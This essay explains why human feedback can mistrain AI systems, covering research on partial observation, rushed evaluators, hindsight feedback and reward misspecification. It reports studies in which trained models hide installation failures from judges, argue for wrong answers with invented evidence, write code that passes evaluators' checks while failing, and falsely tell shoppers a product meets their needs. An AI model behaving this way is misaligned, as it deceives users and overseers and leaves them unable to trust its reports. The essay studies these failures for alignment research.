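The comparison formula can give a false result when people cannot compare the two options. If they pick each option half the time, the formula gives a difference in return of ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, an exact tie. If they still split evenly when emigrating comes with $1,000, the formula implies that $1,000 is worth nothing. But the same people would always take $1,000 over nothing, so no single return function fits both sets of choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*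 (2025) attributes this to the usual way of collecting preference data, which forces people to choose, and notes that this can make a fully rational person look error-prone. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors say that they could not tell, but their reward model still gave every clip a number.

Some decision theorists consider gaps irrational because they seem to expose people to exploitation. Suppose the woman has a visa to emigrate and $1,000. She swaps both for the right to stay, then swaps the right to stay for the visa alone. Each swap is permissible because she prefers neither option to the other, but together they leave her with the same visa and $1,000 less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap, because the visa alone is worse than the visa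 and $1,000 she gave up in the first. The researchers also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

How much this matters depends on the task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to trade off their values when they buy groceries, plan a trip or do maths homework, and that a single reward number can be adequate for an AI system with such a narrow job. The flood plan is harder because it requires weighing money against a churchyard, and some families' homes against other families' safety. For broader systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit the system's role, such as those of a good assistant. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that such standards can conflict in the same way. A good assistant should presumably be both honest and kind, and there is also no fixed rate for trading one against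 the other.

### Actual judges and ideal ones

These points may seem to favour human feedback. If no instrument measures goodness, and values depend on people, then perhaps a flood plan is good only because people judge it good. On this view, anyone who overrules the officials is just relying on another human judgment, and human judgment has to be the ground truth because there is no other standard.

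The premise may well be correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because "human judgment" can mean either the judgments people make or those they would make under better conditions. Ideal-advisor theories in philosophy hold that the second kind determines what is good for a person. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie with full knowledge of his condition would want him to drink clear fluids, and for Railton this makes the fluids good for him.

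The advice has to suit the actual person, not his ideal self. Michael Smith, who explains reasons for action by what a fully rational version of a person would want, gives the example of a squash player who has just lost badly. If the player were perfectly calm, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But he is actually so angry that he would hit his opponent if he got that close, so his calm self would advise him to leave.

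Given this distinction, judges can be wrong even if value depends entirely on people. Officials who rate a plan highly because of a faulty flood map are wrong by the standard of what they would advise if they knew about the fault. The distinction also explains why ratings work so well for jokes, where better information would rarely change whether the listener was amused. It suggests that giving judges more facts and more time would improve feedback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly favour giving more weight to decisions people made after longer thought.

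But the ideal advisor's verdict is as unobservable as the utility function, so no contractor can supply it. Carroll and colleagues note that Roderick Firth, who proposed an early theory of this type, required an ideal observer to know and perceive everything. They doubt that anyone could reach such a state, or that a person has one "true reward function". Developers can improve the conditions under which people judge, but they cannot check how far the resulting judgments are from the ideal advisor's.

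Ideal advisors also might not all agree. The impatient official already knew the real flood risk, so more information would not change his choice. Diana could know everything about exercise in either of her moods. A fully informed advisor to the cold-water students would still have to decide whether feelings or memories count for more. The emigrant's gap might remain even after she learned everything about both countries.

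Perfect judges would not solve the whole training problem either. Tyre asks whether omniscient raters would remove the danger of biased ratings, and Wentworth says they roughly would. But he adds that a system could still end up pursuing either people's happiness or ratings that indicate happiness, because the two would match throughout training and could differ afterwards.

These disagreements do not affect every choice. An embankment that collapses because someone misread the soil survey is worse than the same embankment on sound ground. That is true however patient an official is, for residents now and in 20 years, and however anyone weighs the churchyard against money. If the officials rate the unsound plan higher, they are wrong, even if the town has no single utility.

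## Judging from what the judge can see

People who judge AI systems often see only part of what they are judging, like officials who approve an embankment from a plan without examining the bad ground under it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the judges believed it had grasped the ball and approved, so their feedback rewarded the wrong behaviour.

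AI assistants now do much of their work out of sight, reading web pages that the user never opens and running commands whose output nobody checks. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what a system learns from RLHF when the judges see only part of what it did.

### What training maximises

In their model, the AI system sees the full state of the world at each step, while the judge sees only an observation of it, such as a log file. Several trajectories can produce the same log. The judge therefore has a belief, B, which assigns a probability to each trajectory that might lie behind the log. The perceived return of a log is the average true return of those trajectories, weighted by B:

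perceived return of a log = sum over trajectories of B(trajectory, given the log) × true return of that trajectory

The judge still cares about what really happened, but has to estimate it. Lang and colleagues assume that judges choose between logs by the usual sigmoid formula, with perceived returns in place of true ones. Given unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then learns the perceived return of every trajectory, up to a constant. Training therefore maximises J_obs, the average perceived return of a policy's trajectories, when it should maximise J, their average true return.

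Suppose a system installs software for a user, and the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 5, a failure that the user can see is worth 0, and a failure that leaves no trace in the log is worth −1, because the user carries on as if the software worked. Successes and hidden failures both produce a clean log. A judge who is 80% confident that a clean log means success estimates its return as 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8.

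The hidden failure therefore scores 3.8 and the visible one 0, although the hidden one is worse. Even a careful judge can make this mistake. Perhaps 80% of clean logs did come from successes when the judge formed this belief, but training can change that percentage.

The system could also write a long log that proves a success. Reading it takes the user so much time that a working result is then worth only 3. The averages for the three behaviours are:

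| What the system does | True return | Perceived return, judge 80% confident in clean logs | Perceived return, judge 30% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves failures visible | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Hides failures | 2.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Leaves failures visible and proves successes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Training teaches the system to hide failures if the judge is trusting, and to write long logs if the judge is suspicious. The best behaviour, in the first row, doesn't score highest at any level of confidence. Hiding failures scores highest above about 42%, and the long log does below that.

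This happens because the judge's belief stays the same whatever the system does. Lang and colleagues show that if the judge knew which policy had produced each log, and reasoned perfectly, average perceived and true returns would be equal. A clean log would score 5 if it came from a system that never hides failures, and 2 if it came from one that always hides them. The first system would then average 2.5 and the second 2. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that collecting fresh comparisons as a system changes, as Christiano and colleagues did, could help only if the judges find out about the hidden failures.

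### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues use the judge's errors to define two ways a policy can look better than the truly best one while being worse. A trajectory's overestimation error is how far its perceived return exceeds its true return, and its underestimation error is how far its perceived return falls below its true return. Either error is zero if the judge doesn't err in that direction.

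A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its average overestimation error and average perceived return are both higher than those of the truly best policy. With the trusting judge, each hidden failure looks 4.8 better than it is. Half of all installations fail, so hiding failures raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 2.4 and the average perceived return from 1.9 to 3.8. A policy can meet this definition without any intention to deceive, as long as it systematically creates false beliefs and scores better as a result.

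A policy shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the optimal policy's. The suspicious judge values a clean log at 0.8, so a quiet success looks 4.2 worse than it is. Long logs remove this error, but they also reduce the true return from 2.5 to 1.5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan the next steps, but instead spends the whole hour on last week's work, which leaves the adviser better informed about it but hurts the research.

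Their main theorem is that when RLHF goes wrong because of partial observation, at least one of these two must occur. The proof starts from an identity:

J_obs − J = average overestimation error − average underestimation error

In the example with the trusting judge and hidden failures, this gives 3.8 − 2.0 = 2.4 − 0.6. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best lowers J and raises J_obs, so the left side grows. The right side must grow too, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. If overestimation rises, the new policy shows deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also risen. If underestimation falls, it shows overjustification, because J has also fallen.

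The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the policy that looks best is not truly best, and that the truly best policy does not look equally good. The link to RLHF further assumes unlimited comparisons, judges who follow the formula, and training that finds the policy with the highest score. Lang and colleagues consider their picture of the judge optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. But the theorem does not specify how large the errors are, so a policy that misleads judges very slightly also satisfies it.

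The natural response is to use more suspicious judges, and one of their examples shows when this works. A system installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The drivers alone are worth 1 and both together are worth 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total to −4. Suppressing the error message incurs a further adjustable penalty, set to 1 here, which brings the total to −5. Successful installations appear in the log. If the log confirms only the drivers, the system either stopped there or hid a failure.

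When CUDA is likely to install correctly, the best policy is to try installing it without hiding errors. But training favours hiding errors unless the judge is more than 83% sure that silence in the log means a hidden failure. A judge that suspicious produces the right behaviour here because a successful installation is visible in the log.

The same judge also favors the wrong policy when CUDA would install only one time in ten. The best policy is then to stop after the drivers, for a true return of 1. But a judge who is 90% sure that silence in the log means a hidden failure values stopping at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Attempting the installation without hiding errors averages 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5. Because the judge rates this higher, training teaches the system to attempt an installation that nearly always fails.

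### When developers know what the judge believes

Ordinary RLHF interprets each choice as if the judge had seen everything. Developers who knew the judge's beliefs could correct for this. In the software example, comparisons reveal that a clean log has a perceived return of 3.8 if a visible failure counts as 0. Given the judge's 80% confidence, this means that

0.8 × (worth of a success) + 0.2 × (worth of a hidden failure) = 3.8

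The true values of 5 and −1 fit this equation, but so do 3 and 7, which would make a hidden failure better than a success. Judges with either set of values would make identical choices between logs, so more comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish the two sets. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine the true return up to a constant and a remaining uncertainty, which they call the ambiguity. Unlike the constant, the ambiguity can affect which policy is best. In one of their examples, a return function that fits all the feedback leads to a policy even worse than the one from ordinary RLHF.

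Sometimes other comparisons supply the missing information. If judges also see some cases where an independent test proves that the software works, we can infer from their choices that a success is worth 5. A hidden failure must then be worth (3.8 − 0.8 × 5) / 0.2 = −1. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the judge's choices about other installations remove the ambiguity, because the return is a sum of rewards for individual states and the same states appear in several logs.

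The correction also depends on knowing the judge's confidence accurately. If developers assumed 70% instead of 80%, they would calculate (3.8 − 0.7 × 5) / 0.3 = 1 and conclude that a hidden failure is better than a visible one. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but the error of ten percentage points in this example is large enough to change which failure looks better.

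They tested the correction on simulated judges whose beliefs they had specified. In four settings with a handful of states each, ordinary RLHF never learned the best policy. The corrected version learned it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine which policy was best.

Real judges don't assign a probability to every possible history of the world, so nobody could write down B for the flood plan. In their follow-up, Lang and Forré replace B with a simpler model, in which a judge thinks in features, such as how high an embankment is and how firm the ground is. The true return is the sum of the plan's actual features, each multiplied by how much the judge cares about it. The judge's feedback is the same sum, but with the features the judge believes the plan has.

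Suppose the officials rate a plan 10, believing that it has a high embankment on firm ground. They rate a second plan 2, knowing that its equally high embankment stands on mud. If a plan's score is the sum of the values of its features, height is worth 2 to them and firm ground is worth 8. The soil survey for the first plan then turns out to be wrong, and its embankment stands on mud too. The officials' rating of that plan was mistaken, but it still gives information about what they care about, so a system given both their beliefs and the true ground conditions can correct the score to 2.

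The second plan is essential because, if the officials had assumed that all high embankments stand on firm ground, a rating of 10 could have been entirely for height or entirely for the ground. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the judge believes are present in some observation. So in principle, judges could be wrong about every plan they see and still reveal their values completely, as long as their beliefs vary enough and someone knows what they believe.

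In practice, nobody has a full list of the features that officials think in. Lang and Forré show that a substitute list can be good enough if its features translate linearly into the judge's own, in a way that matches the judge's beliefs. They make a preliminary proposal, without experiments, to take the substitute from the internal representations of large AI models, because interpretability researchers have found linear translations from these to concepts that people recognise. A richer list is more likely to include what the officials care about, but it probably also leaves more ambiguity, because their beliefs then have to vary in more ways. The pointers problem also arises again, because a model with no representation of the spirits in the churchyard could not describe what the family believes about the embankment. The correction also depends on what the system itself knows about the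 ground, which developers would have to find a way to elicit.

### Judges with three minutes

A judge can also miss things for lack of time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks with known correct answers, then compared people's evaluations of the models' work before and after RLHF.

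In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of whom said they were teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for this task, one trained on evaluations of such arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

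| Task | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs judged correct, before RLHF | Wrong outputs judged correct, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote partly wrong programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests. This closely fits the definition of deceptive inflation, since approval and overestimation rose together.

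Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect may come from errors in the training setup. During training on the question task, the reward models never received the passage, so they could not score answers for correctness. The language model received only the beginning of the passage, which they estimate was too little to determine the answer in about 88% of cases. Training could therefore do little to make the model's answers correct, though it could still make them more convincing.

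Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to over 70%, where guessing would give 50%. When they removed the full passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to 50%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or test the task-specific reward model. The original researchers replied that shortened inputs are common outside the largest companies, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text.

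The question-answering results are therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, but better evidence about the case Lang and colleagues' theory describes, in which a model is trained on verdicts from a judge who cannot see what makes an answer right. The repeat training suggests that access to the passage matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from a better-informed reward model and how much from a better-informed language model.

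The programming result has held up better. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. The reward in this task came from a simple rule rather than a learned model of human judgment. A program scored 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise, where the full set averaged 34 tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. It correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well (0.59) as those verdicts did with one another (0.63). A judge with ten minutes sees no sign of failure in a program that passes the easy tests and fails the hard ones. Training on the easy tests raised approval by 14 points with almost no gain in working programs.

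## Judging before the consequences arrive

Even officials who could see everything about the flood plan would have to forecast 20 years of weather, repairs and house-building to rate it.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when training relies on such forecasts. It separates a person's conversation with an AI system from what the person does afterwards, and defines utility as the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards discounted. The **foresight value** of a conversation is the utility the person expects when it ends. The **hindsight value** is the utility predicted by a separate model of the world, which does not take the conversation as an input.

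In both cases, the conversation affects what the person goes on to do. For the foresight value, it also affects how well the person expects that to turn out, so a system can raise the foresight value by making people too optimistic.

One of their shopping scenarios, slightly simplified, shows the effect. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. Buying the cheapest set that meets the requirement would score 1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying a set without 8K scores −1.

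| What the chatbot tells the customer | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest one has 8K | Buys it | 1 | −1 |

Training rewards the false claim if customers rate the chatbot when the conversation ends, but penalises the claim if they rate the chatbot after unpacking the television.

A television's resolution is a fact about the present, so this case resembles the hidden failures in the software example. But a system can influence forecasts of the future in the same way. If the cheap flood plan's wording persuades the officials that the flood risk is 30% instead of 50%, they will expect the plan to cost 22 million instead of 34 million. They will then rate it higher, even though the actual flood risk hasn't changed.

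### Training with simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues propose collecting feedback after the outcome instead of before it. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they use simulated ones. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a language model predicts the result, and the judge gives feedback after seeing the prediction.

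Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the user and the judge and predicted the outcomes, so no human judges took part in the training. Smaller Llama models served as the assistants, which advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each user chose among three options, and only the assistant had access to the options' features. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting.

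In the shopping setting, training one assistant on immediate feedback raised its average rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average utility of its users' choices fell to −0.71. Training the same assistant on simulated hindsight instead produced a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18. Immediate feedback also raised ratings and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings.

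The researchers then tested two shopping assistants on 200 people, with half using each one. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

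| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned items | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, participants rated the two assistants almost equally, although one led people to much worse purchases. Liang and colleagues found that these ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, but found no significant correlation among people who used the other. The reliability of a rating made before the outcome therefore seems to depend on how honest the system is, which the person giving the rating may have no way of knowing.

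The benefits also carried over to tasks unrelated to shopping. On a set of tests of whether a model invents facts, average accuracy was 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on simulated hindsight.

### What simulated hindsight leaves out

The study is good evidence that delaying feedback can stop training from rewarding false claims, but it provides little evidence about long-run outcomes. The median participant finished in just under five minutes. The experimenters also chose the requirement and wrote the utility formula, so participants did not have to work out what they wanted or rate ten years of owning a television from memory.

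The simulator's task was also easy, because the outcome was whether an item had a certain feature. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own much smaller model, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. A weaker model might do far worse at simulating the flood plan, which would require predicting rainfall, budgets and house-building.

They argue that errors in the simulator are less dangerous than errors in a person's forecast, because the assistant can't change the simulator's errors by what it tells the user. This is an advantage, but the assistant could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator predicted too little rain, training would favour cheap plans in every town.

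Hindsight also usually covers only the option the person chose. In one of the paper's failure cases, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, found that it had adjustable racks, and so saw no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the judge the facts about all the items, which would reveal that the $770 model had them too. A town cannot do this with real outcomes, because if it builds the embankment, nobody will find out how the cheap plan would have turned out.

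Liang and colleagues prove that the further ahead judges see, the closer their choices come to those they would make after seeing all the consequences. How quickly this happens depends on the discount rate. Suppose each year's reward is between 0 and 1, and each year counts 5% less than the one before. The total is then at most 20. After 20 years, later rewards could still shift the comparison between two plans by about 7. An embankment can last longer than 20 years, so even a judge who waited that long might choose wrongly.

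### How well people forecast over decades

Judges who cannot wait for the consequences need to forecast them well. There is little evidence on how well people forecast decades ahead, and old forecasts are often too vague to score, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a rare exception, which scored forecasts people made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead.

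The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers or that particular borders would change. The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error, known as the Brier score. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. A more demanding baseline gives every country the true overall rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

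| Average squared error | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, true overall rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, true overall rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

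People can sometimes forecast changes 25 years ahead. Over that period, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. For border changes, the specialists' averages were 37% and 14%, and they did no better than the other forecasters.

Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. There were also only 47 forecasters, 15 of them nuclear specialists. Three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) account for all the nuclear changes, so a few lucky guesses could have made a large difference. On the other hand, the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and might have done better with more time.

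Flood planning probably involves both kinds of question. Engineers can estimate flood risk from long records of river levels, but the town's budget in year 15 may be as hard to predict as a border.

The study also found a mistake that matters for any slow risk. Most forecasters who saw some risk in the first five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. If the chance of an event is f in each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

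1 − (1 − f)^T

A 3.6% chance of flooding each year means about a 50% chance of at least one flood in 19 years. An official who thinks of the risk as "a few per cent" could badly underestimate the long-run risk even if all their facts about the river are right.

Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, which suggests that much of the error at that distance was random. Averaging would help much less with forecasts of AI progress, where people have mostly erred in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

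The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd also lists forecasts that held up. For example, he and most other people expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment. Forecasts over one year were fairly good too. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though the same group underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. People can evidently see much further ahead in some subjects than in others, and a judge's confidence is a poor guide to how far.

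### Whether sound expected values are enough

A defender of human feedback could reply that judges don't need to know what will happen. Officials who correctly put the chance of the flood at 50% can work out that the solid plan is better on average. If judges' ratings matched expected utility, training on them would produce the policy with the best average results.

This is correct, and a sound forecast can even be a better basis for training than a real outcome. The cheap plan costs 4 million if there is no flood and 64 million if there is one, while the solid plan always costs 29 million. Suppose many similar towns face this choice, and judges compare the plans after seeing one outcome of each. Half see no flood and pick the cheap plan, and the other half see a flood and pick the solid one. Under the usual comparison formula, this even split implies equal returns, although the solid plan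 costs 5 million less on average.

If the chance of a flood were 45%, the cheap plan would still cost more on average, at 31 million. But 55% of the judges would now pick it, so the reward model would learn that the cheap plan is better. Hindsight comparisons record how often a plan wins but little about how badly it fails. Training could avoid this by averaging the losses, or by showing each judge many possible futures for each plan.

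So the case for human feedback requires judges' expected values to be sound, including for effects they have never thought about, but it does not require judges to predict the actual outcome.

### When unforeseeable effects cancel out

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we have almost no idea what our actions will lead to in the long run. In his best-known example, quoted in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (Shiller, 2020), a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman called Angie in about 100 BC. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so sparing her led to millions of deaths that nobody could have foreseen.

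Lenman used this against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences. But anyone who rates a plan by its results faces the same problem, since small actions have such effects too. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) gives the example of helping an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Those children affect others for thousands of years.

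Greaves argues that these effects don't all fade away or cancel out. If each effect is independent and equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects. It is about 80 units after 10,000 effects and about 800 after a million. The benefit to the old woman is tiny by comparison, so nobody can be much more than 50% sure that helping her has better consequences overall.

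Shiller disagrees, assuming that genuine chance is common in nature. Placing the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't change which card someone is likely to draw after a fair shuffle. Similarly, 2,000 years of chance events might have left the probability of someone like Hitler about the same whether or not the bandit spared Angie.

Greaves's own answer is that the unforeseeable effects, though large in fact, cancel out in expectation. Helping the old woman might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past her, and there is no reason to think one is more likely than the other. If the two possibilities get equal probability, they contribute exactly zero to the difference in expected value, and only the foreseeable effects remain.

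The answer relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. Lenman rejects this principle, and without restrictions it can lead to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know nothing about its colour, you could give "red" a probability of a half, because the book is either red or not, or one in ten, if there are ten possible colours. A possible repair is to apply the principle only where the possibilities divide up naturally. Greaves concludes that this kind of reasoning is much less problematic than Lenman thought. That seems right in the old woman's case, because each possibility has an exact mirror image.

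This removes a large part of the problem for judges. Building an embankment will change which of the town's residents meet and which children are born, but the officials can ignore all of these effects when they rate the plan.

### When they don't cancel

Greaves thinks other cases are harder. In what she calls complex cluelessness, people have specific reasons to expect an action to have certain indirect effects, but some of those reasons favor the action and others count against it. Because the reasons aren't symmetric, the principle of indifference doesn't apply.

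An embankment could easily have such effects. It makes the land behind it look safe, so people may build there. New homes could bring in taxes that pay for repairs, or they could turn a rare breach into a much larger disaster. Suppose the net effect is a gain or a loss of 20 million. If the two were equally likely, they would cancel out and the solid plan would keep its average lead of 5 million. But the officials' evidence about housing, taxes and floods might support any probability from 30% to 70% that the effect is a gain.

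| Probability that new building brings a gain | Average effect of new building | Solid plan's lead over the cheap plan |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −8 million | −3 million |
| 50% | 0 | 5 million |
| 70% | +8 million | 13 million |

The solid plan is better only if the probability is above 37.5%, and well-informed officials could disagree about whether it is. An AI system could also influence the rating most easily in such cases. A plan that presents the argument about taxes in detail and mentions the argument about breaches briefly could raise an official's estimate from 30% to 70% without any false statements.

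More evidence can sometimes help. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen discusses whether saving lives raises or lowers birth rates, a question on which different types of study disagree. A commenter in the online discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* objects that economists have good reasons to trust some of these types more than others. However, the discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes.

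Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, is more hopeful because certain patterns of action may tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can predict what a single action will lead to. Training similarly aims at a good pattern of action, since it produces a policy that will act in many cases. The officials may be unable to say whether new building will help or hurt their own town, but records from a hundred towns with embankments could show what usually happens. Such records would help most with familiar types of plan. For a new type, the officials would still have to rely on their own forecasts and on whatever the plan's author told them.

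## When the learned reward mistakes means for ends

Training can go wrong even if the officials see everything and forecast perfectly, because people approve of many things as means to an end. An official who approves a soil survey wants it as a step towards an embankment that will keep the town dry. Her approval expresses the survey's value, meaning the return she expects from there onward, but standard training treats it as reward.

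Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, introduce the problem with an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

Rewarding useful steps can speed up learning, because the system doesn't have to reach the goal before it gets any reward. But Marklund and colleagues show that in some environments, even slightly confusing means with ends leads to the worst possible behaviour.

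### A stepping stone that outscores the goal

Their model has three states:

- The common state is worth 0. Each time the system tries to leave, it succeeds with probability e.
- The stepping stone is worth −1. The system can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal is worth M. After one step there, the system returns to the common state.

The aim is to earn the highest average reward per step. Suppose M is 20 and e is 1/100. A system that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. Its average reward is (−1 + 20) / 102, or about 0.19, the best possible. A system that stays on the stepping stone forever averages −1, the worst possible.

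Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 1 instead of −1.

| Chance of leaving the common state | What the system does | True average | Learned average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Moves on to the goal | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 100 | Stays on the stepping stone | −1 | 1 |
| 1 in 15 | Moves on to the goal | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| 1 in 15 | Stays on the stepping stone | −1 | 1 |

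When the chance of leaving, e, is 1 in 100, training favours staying on the stepping stone, even though the learned reward for the goal, M, is 20 times as high. The system can collect the smaller reward at every step, but it reaches the goal about once in 102 steps. Training favours staying whenever the learned reward for the stepping stone is above eM / (1 + e), which is about 0.2 here. When e is 1/15, this threshold rises to 1.25, so the same error does no harm.

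Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by treating the learned reward as a blend:

learned reward = (1 − b) × true reward + b × value

Here b is the share of value in the blend, and the learned reward may also differ by a constant or a choice of unit. When e is 1/100, the stepping stone has a value of about 18.6 and the goal about 19.8, counting the common state as 0. The stepping stone's value is high because the goal is only one step away. A blend with about 6% value is then enough to make staying the policy that scores higher. When e is 1/15, the blend needs about 13% value.

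Their first theorem is that for any minimum share of value b, however small, the system will choose the worst policy if M is large enough and e is small enough. The proof uses an e below b/3 and an M above 9/b². For a 10% share, that means a chance of leaving below 1 in 30 and a goal worth more than 900, although the example above needs much less.

The theorem covers only this three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real reward models will rarely be an exact blend of reward and value. They think the problem is likely to arise more widely when the system can't often visit some high-reward states but can easily revisit some high-value states whose reward is below average.

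A flood programme could meet both conditions. The town finishes an embankment perhaps once in 50 years, but it can pay for another survey every month. If an AI system ran the programme and received a learned reward each month, it might earn the most reward by commissioning surveys forever.

### How comparisons teach value as reward

The same researchers also show how standard training can produce this confusion. They assume that a judge compares clips by adding the reward within each clip to the value of the state where it ends, while the reward model counts only the reward within the clip. Their second theorem says that the learned reward then equals the value plus a constant, under these conditions:

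- There are unlimited comparisons, and the judge's choices follow the usual sigmoid formula.
- Each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state.
- The comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain of other states.

Both clips start in the same state, so the reward for that state cancels out. That leaves only the values of the two end states to explain the judge's choice, and the reward model learns those values as reward.

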